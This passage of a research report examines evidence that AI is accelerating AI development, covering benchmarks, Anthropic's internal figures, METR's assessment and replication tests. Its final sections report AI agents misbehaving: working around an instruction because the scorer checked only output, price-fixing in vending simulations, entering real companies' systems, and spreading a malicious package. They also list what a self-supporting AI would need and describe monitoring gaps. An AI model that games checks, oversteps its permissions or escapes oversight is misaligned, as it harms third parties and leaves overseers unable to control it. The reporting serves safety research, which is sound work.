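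OpenAI's figures show how much this can matter in research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published data on its agents' performance on work assigned by employees. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on this work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Results varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

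Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such data discredit the usual extrapolations. He finds that, at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from the METR trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. He is right that a METR horizon is not the length of an ordinary research task that AI can take over. But his ratios compare real work with an extrapolation, and 80% is a demanding threshold when nobody has checked that every task is possible. If a fifth of the requests were impossible as written, even a perfect system could not get above 80%. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, forecasts that use the doubling time measured on METR's tasks would put the automation of research too early.

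### Tests closer to AI research

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same piece of code, which trains a small language model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Clark, in *Import AI 455*, lists the average results:

| Model | Date | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× |
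| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Claude's 52× doesn't make it 13 times as good, because speed-ups multiply. Reaching 52× is like quadrupling the code's speed almost three times in a row. If each round took a person equally long, reaching 52× would take 11 to 23 hours, and probably more in practice because the easy improvements come first. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The steady rise on an unchanged test is better evidence of progress than the final number.

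A pilot experiment measured how much a better model helps a person with similar work. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment compared two strong models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI.

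Other tests cover different parts of a researcher's job. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, when one of its creators declared the benchmark solved. MLE-Bench uses 75 past machine learning competitions, and the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. In PostTrainBench, agents improve small pretrained models. The best agents scored between 25% and 28% in April 2026, while the developers' own finished versions of those models scored 51%. In the later *RSI Arena* experiment, the best agent closed about three-quarters of a similar gap. This suggests that the developers' lead has shrunk, although the two tests used different models and budgets.

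METR's time-horizon suite now includes RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems that METR built. These problems are closer to a real research contract than most of the other tasks in the suite. One is to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer questions. However, the AI system is still given the goal and the scoring method.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests paid work outside AI research, so it bears more on whether AI systems could earn money. Agents attempt real freelance projects, and judges decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This rise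 is strong evidence that AI is also improving at tasks a program can't score.

Freelance projects come with a written brief, but a good employee often has to work without one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None of them, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Whether anyone has measured research taste

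Most of these tests leave out research taste, because their designers have already chosen the problem. Anthropic's next-step test is one of the few attempts to measure part of it. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

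Anthropic had picked these moments because the person had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, where the person's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At these rates, if p is the share of moments at which researchers choose badly, a model's suggestion would be better 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) of the time. That exceeds one half only if researchers choose badly at more than about two-thirds of moments, which seems unlikely.

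This may be slightly unfair to the model, since a suggestion as good as the researcher's doesn't count as a win. The judge also knew that the researcher's choice had worked out, but could only guess how the alternative would have gone. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real but hard to extrapolate. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a small part of taste compared with deciding which investigations to start, and it can take months to find out whether a decision of that kind was good.

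In a more ambitious task from METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design presumably didn't have to be useful to METR to meet the bar. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

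These results suggest that judgement is improving, but they don't show how fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Anthropic suggests that taste may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. That is possible, but models learned to explain jokes from a huge amount of human writing, and there are far fewer written records of researchers choosing between projects and finding out years later whether they chose well.

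A better test would give people and AI systems the same compute and let each group choose its own experiments. Independent researchers would judge the findings a year later, but by then the AI systems would be out of date.

### What the discoveries of autumn 2026 add

The evidence on AI's originality, as distinct from its taste, changed quickly. When Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, surveyed the field earlier in 2026, he thought AI could not yet invent radically new ideas. Mathematicians had used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems left by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. Clark also noted that no AI system had shown a more impressive flash of insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's Move 37.

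In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* describes a separate refutation, in which an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, OpenAI released an efficient linear programming algorithm of a kind researchers had sought for decades, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI.

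AI systems can now do more than recombine known answers. The models could not have copied their refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis from the literature, because many results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis was true. They did build on human work, though. The outside experts who accepted OpenAI's October proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory from particle physics, said it lacked proper credit for the earlier research it relied on.

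The discoveries are much weaker evidence of research taste. Mathematicians had already decided that these problems were important. A proof is also either right or wrong, so a company can let a model try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. This works less well in AI research, because testing a new training method costs far more than checking a proof.

A better algorithm on paper also doesn't necessarily speed up AI development. OpenAI also found a method for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, that needs about n√(log n) steps instead of n log n. For a billion data points, this reduces the factor multiplying n from 30 to about 5.5. But the formula leaves out constant factors, which may be large enough to make the new method slower on real chips.

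Before any of these results, Clark argued that AI development rarely needs radical ideas. He said researchers mostly make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. If so, AI systems could do much of the work without being very original. If progress does depend on occasional breakthroughs, the discoveries matter more, because they make it less likely that a loop of AI systems would stall for lack of new ideas. The loop could still stall if the systems used their compute on the wrong ideas.

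## Measurements inside AI companies

A test shows what a model can do with a prepared task, but not how much the model speeds up a company's research, where people still choose the problems and wait for chips. AI companies hold most of the evidence on that speedup. Anthropic has published some of its own figures, and in 2026 it let METR examine many more.

### Code and self-reports at Anthropic

The simplest measurement is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026 the share had passed 80%. Anthropic's leaders have spoken of 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, since its tracking misses some of Claude's work and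 ordinary software generates some of the remaining lines.

The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code and not just suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents began working alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that when code takes less effort to write, people do jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on them. Counting those years as time saved would exaggerate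 how much faster the company's main work is going.

Anthropic's staff don't all agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged those sessions, and the success rate can also change when people ask for different things.

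In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower. A LessWrong thread by wunan quotes a reading of an earlier Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a new model), in which heavy users reported a median uplift of two times and a mean above three. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026, staff put the effect of the best internal model at about 12 times on average, answering informal Slack polls with emoji reactions. The figures of 2, 4 and 12 come from different groups and questions, so they are a poor basis for a trend line.

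### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A randomised trial that METR published in July 2025 gives good reason to distrust such estimates. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

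Those developers had the tools of early 2025, when the best models had time horizons of an hour or two. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speedup. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. By then, many developers kept tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true benefit was probably larger. The trials show that people can badly misjudge their own uplift, but we can't infer from them what the uplift was at Anthropic with much stronger models.

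Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried a different check in April 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asked what else would be true if the fourfold figure were right. That depends on what "four times as productive" means, and he distinguished several possibilities:

- AI helps as much as if every employee could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.
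- AI helps as much as making the staff four times as large.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI does three-quarters of the work.

The first is by far the strongest. Putting four times as many people on a project doesn't cut the time it takes to a quarter, and last week's work probably included jobs that people took on only because AI made them easy.

Greenblatt estimated how much faster AI would improve if the strongest version were true. He assumed that, with the same compute for experiments, the speed of algorithmic research grows as researcher speed to the power 0.55, so this research would be about 2.15 times as fast. He also assumed that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓). A speedup that large should be visible in the models.

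Greenblatt doubted that it was happening. He guessed that AI made Anthropic's employees about 1.55 times as fast, which by the same formula speeds up overall progress by less than a fifth. He also objected to a claim in the Mythos Preview system card that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic was seeing, or about a 40-fold uplift. By his formula, it would take only a 5.3-fold uplift.

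### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for that acceleration directly. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try and did not receive access to. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR's staff used mostly to analyse the data.

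The analysis measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. It also included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates matter because a model can help with research for months before its release, or without ever being released. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

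| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |

A speedup of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes mainly from assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. A combined score has to equate a rise from 80% to 90% on a hard test with a rise of some size on an easier one. If the scale gives more weight to the hardest questions, recent progress looks faster. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data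 can't be used to determine which scale is right.

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated how good its earlier models were, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would instead make the comparison with their models misleading.

Mowshowitz points out that the newer, unreleased models stay on the steeper line, which rules out the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old pace. The public models alone would have left that possibility open. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

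METR based its overall judgement on more than the index, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded that explanation without endorsing it, and said the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

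Most of the team, but not all, thought progress had about doubled. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

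### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, stresses this finding because more compute is the usual reason for a better model. That leaves better algorithms, better training data, a larger staff and more compute for experiments as possible causes. AI may have contributed to any of these except the increase in compute for experiments.

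METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but called the guess very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, when the faster pace began. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause.

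If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026 at less than 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. By Greenblatt's formula, a factor of 1.7 corresponds to an uplift of 3.7, close to the figure staff had reported in March, which he had doubted. But the assessment came half a year later, when staff had better models.

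The 80% figure is the weakest part of the assessment for anyone outside Anthropic, because the reasons for it are redacted. Even so, the public evidence is more consistent with people using AI to speed up research than with AI doing the research alone. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon be able to.

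*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of that analysis too.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Under the version in force since July 2026, the company meets it when two things are true:

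1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more compute or other inputs.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion for other reasons, but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It objected that the staff survey was small, with coarse questions and poor framing, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

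Anthropic was more cautious in the August report, saying that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests were reaching their maximum scores (Benzinga, 2026). At the same time, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

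METR also read the private version, and Brinsa describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. It also concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

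In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The wording of the policy supports her view. It requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause, so an estimated speedup of about two times, mostly due to AI, seems to be enough. The best reason for doubt is the comparison period. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above that average, a factor of 1.9 falls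 to about 1.6. Without the redacted data, outsiders can't tell whether this correction is needed. Progress at 1.6 times the fastest earlier rate would still be a large change, whether or not it met the policy's threshold.

### From doubled progress to researchers ten times as fast

Cotra also argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Her calculation has three steps, and each relies on an assumption:

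1. Progress depends on both algorithms and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress, so they must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times. This follows if algorithms used to supply between two-thirds and half of all progress. She widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
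2. Algorithmic research depends on both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the Cobb-Douglas form, with equal weights and no extra compute. Speeding up algorithmic progress by some factor then takes the square of that factor in labour, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.
3. Ideas get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Since the human staff still grows at about its old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at about 10.

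She means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one day, not that each one does the work of a ten-person team. She doubts that hiring more people, however many, could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. The next table applies the first two steps to several sets of them.

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Algorithms' earlier share of progress | Weight of labour in research | Uplift needed |
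|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ | 0.5 | 9 |
| 2 | ⅔ | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | ⅔ | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | ⅔ | 0.3 | 21 |
| 1.7 | ⅔ | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| 1.3 | ⅔ | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Greenblatt considers weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and changing only the weights to these values moves the answer from 21 to below 4. In the last row, which uses METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers and attributes 80% of the increase to AI, an uplift of about two would be enough. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. She notes that it agrees well with the 12 that staff reported in an October emoji poll, but such a poll could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

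Whatever the exact figures, the third step implies that the current uplift alone can't keep progress at twice its old pace. If models stopped getting better at research today, progress would gradually fall back towards the rate that growth in staff and compute can sustain. A lasting doubling is therefore evidence that the uplift is large and has been growing.

The result also bears on the economists' argument about compute. In the earlier CES example, no amount of labour could more than double research effort without more chips, so algorithms could not have improved 2.5 times as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks are wrong. He adds that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, which he thinks was always the more plausible worry. To those who doubt that AI caused the acceleration, he replies that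 if research effort did not rise much, each unit of effort must be producing more progress than before, which also strengthens the feedback loop.

### Benchmarks, the share sale and the limits of one company

The acceleration factor measures progress on tests, and Anthropic knows which tests are used. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's independent ones. It also suggests that the faster progress may simply reflect Mythos Preview's larger size, in which case progress would slow again with later models. METR's findings on training compute and the newer internal models are strong evidence against the second explanation but weaker evidence against the first, since a company can tune each new model to the same tests.

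Anthropic's tests are also becoming too easy. When models approach full marks, further progress hardly raises their scores, so the tests would understate the acceleration.

More fundamentally, METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may not have doubled. For example, OpenAI's agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than their time horizons on METR's tests would suggest. But progress on well-specified tasks matters a great deal for training a successor, because much of the engineering consists of them.

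Anthropic also had money at stake. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's figures on code and productivity were unaudited and appeared within days of its first filing to go public. When the full filing came out in October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that recursive self-improvement was the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. A company with that plan benefits if investors believe its AI is already speeding up its research.

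This objection applies more to the code and survey figures than to METR's estimate, because METR was not paid and controlled its own conclusions. In August, Anthropic told the public less about the acceleration than it wrote in private, whereas a company trying to impress investors would be expected to do the opposite. In September, its chief executive called on the industry to slow down. But Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see, and independent evaluators are only a partial safeguard if they can't publish their main evidence.

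The assessment also covers only one company, which may have been catching up with its rivals. Less is public about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI has reported how often its agents complete research tasks and how much of its research compute they use, but neither figure measures how fast its models are improving. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026 studying a different question, whether the company could catch its internal agents misbehaving. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

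For Google DeepMind, the clearest public measurement is still AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time, which is a gain in one part of the process, not an acceleration factor. Chan and Huamani report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. A similar assessment of OpenAI would show whether the acceleration is general and help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

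### Perplexity as a common measure

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, could be a simpler way to compare progress at different companies.

A language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. For a passage of N tokens, if p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

Perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛ to the three correct tokens in a passage. Their product is 1/64, the cube root is ¼, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

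Perplexity avoids some of the problems with AECI. Measuring it doesn't require writing tasks, timing people on them, or deciding how many easy questions equal a hard one. A model can also keep improving its predictions long after it gets a perfect score on a test.

However, perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Pretraining directly lowers perplexity, but reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary web pages.

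Perplexity would therefore be a poor basis for a limit on AI capabilities. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning and stay within the rules. It could also make a model look like a poor predictor without much difficulty, because training a model to be a helpful assistant often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

Perplexity is more useful for measuring the pace of progress, as long as people treat it as a measure of pretraining alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI published their pretrained models' perplexity on the same new text for several generations in a row, outsiders could check whether pretraining had sped up at either company. They would still need other measures for reinforcement learning and research judgement.

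## Tests and incidents of AI systems obtaining resources

Faster research brings AI systems closer to training their own successors, but the transition also requires them to obtain resources without human help. Until 2026, nearly all the evidence about this came from tests set up by researchers. There are now also several incidents in which AI agents took access or compute that nobody had offered them.

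### What a self-supporting system would need

An AI system that kept itself running without people would need:

1. Its own weights, because without them it depends on whoever has them to run it.
2. Compute, meaning chips to run on, and many more of them to train a successor.
3. Money to rent or buy the chips.
4. Accounts with banks, cloud companies and other services, many of which ask for proof of identity.
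5. A way to stay in operation when machines fail, bills fall due or someone investigates.

A system inside the company that built it has a large advantage because it already runs on the company's chips. It doesn't need money or identity documents unless it tries to operate elsewhere. A system on the open internet would need everything on the list.

Tests of autonomous replication have covered all five needs to some degree, mostly in separate tasks with simulated services. Tests in which an agent runs a business examine whether it can earn money over a longer period, but the experimenters supply the weights, the compute and usually the accounts.

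### Tests of autonomous replication

METR, then called ARC Evals, ran some of the first such tests in 2023. It tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on twelve tasks related to replication, and they completed only the easiest. METR warned that this result did not rule out replication by the next generation of models.

In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a larger set of tests called *RepliBench*. *RepliBench* divides replication into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, copying the model to new machines, and staying on those machines, and tests these with 20 families of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but on the hardest versions of only 9. Models could rent cloud computers and copy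 weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running.

The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. Real replication also requires many steps in a row. A system with a 90% chance of completing each of 20 steps would complete them all only 12% of the time, unless it could recover from its mistakes. UK AISI therefore uses the test mainly to identify models that probably can't replicate because they fail some of the tasks. A model that passes all the tasks might still fail to combine them.

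UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that success on the institute's replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. UK AISI still thought a real attempt at replication would be unlikely to succeed, and had not seen any model make one spontaneously. Models' time horizons have grown several times over since then, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

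### Agents already inside a company

In early 2026, METR studied the easier case, in which agents already run inside an AI company. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

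The agents' advantage came mostly from permissions that people had given them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that an agent often inherits all of its user's permissions, including permission to start jobs on the company's computers. An agent could therefore obtain roughly as much compute as the employee it worked for. Model weights were harder to get because Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access.

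The likely motive was also mundane. Agents usually have limited compute, and training rewards them for appearing to finish the job. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular older model, but the account for it had run out of credit. After noting that the scorer checked only the output, Claude found a free model online and used that instead. This is the instrumental reasoning that Omohundro predicted, on a very small scale and for a goal that people had assigned.

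### Tests of running a business

An agent outside a company would also have to cover its own costs. Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, has an agent run a vending machine business for a year in simulation. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

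In August 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing simulated vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for a human, though competition probably kept profits down. At the $22 an hour that agents cost in Anthropic's study of weak supervisors, $11,182 would pay for about three weeks of research. Running a vending machine should take much less compute than that research, so an AI-run vending business might cover its own running costs long before it could pay for a training run.

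The models also broke rules to make money. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. In an earlier test, Claude Fable 5 joined in price-fixing, which it had previously called unethical. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares this with the deceptive and power-seeking behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 had behaved better, so behaviour has not steadily improved with newer models.

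Agents have done worse at running real businesses. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop in San Francisco in mid-2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold goods below cost. Futurism reported on a similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices, where an agent with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

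Andon Labs later put an agent in charge of a boutique in San Francisco. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a $100,000 budget, according to the newsletter Ninzaverse. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

METR also ran a more open-ended test, giving Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. The agent made nothing in any of four runs. Four days is a short time to start earning, and many people would fail too. But the result fits a wider pattern that 80,000 Hours describes, where agents do well with quick, clear feedback and poorly when they have to rely on judgement.

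Freelance work might suit AI systems better than running a shop. Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index suggests that it could do many paid projects to a professional standard. However, the projects are provided in that test, while an agent supporting itself would also have to find clients, pass identity checks and collect payment.

### Agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents, involving four Claude models, in which a model had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

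In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model entered unrelated accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran that test from earlier points, the model usually kept going, so it may have stopped by luck the first time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after being unable to abandon its task.

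The incident with Claude Mythos 5 is the most relevant to resources. The model was trying to publish a malicious software package, which required an account. It thought it needed a phone number to register, so it looked for money to buy one. It failed to get any money but later opened an account without paying. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

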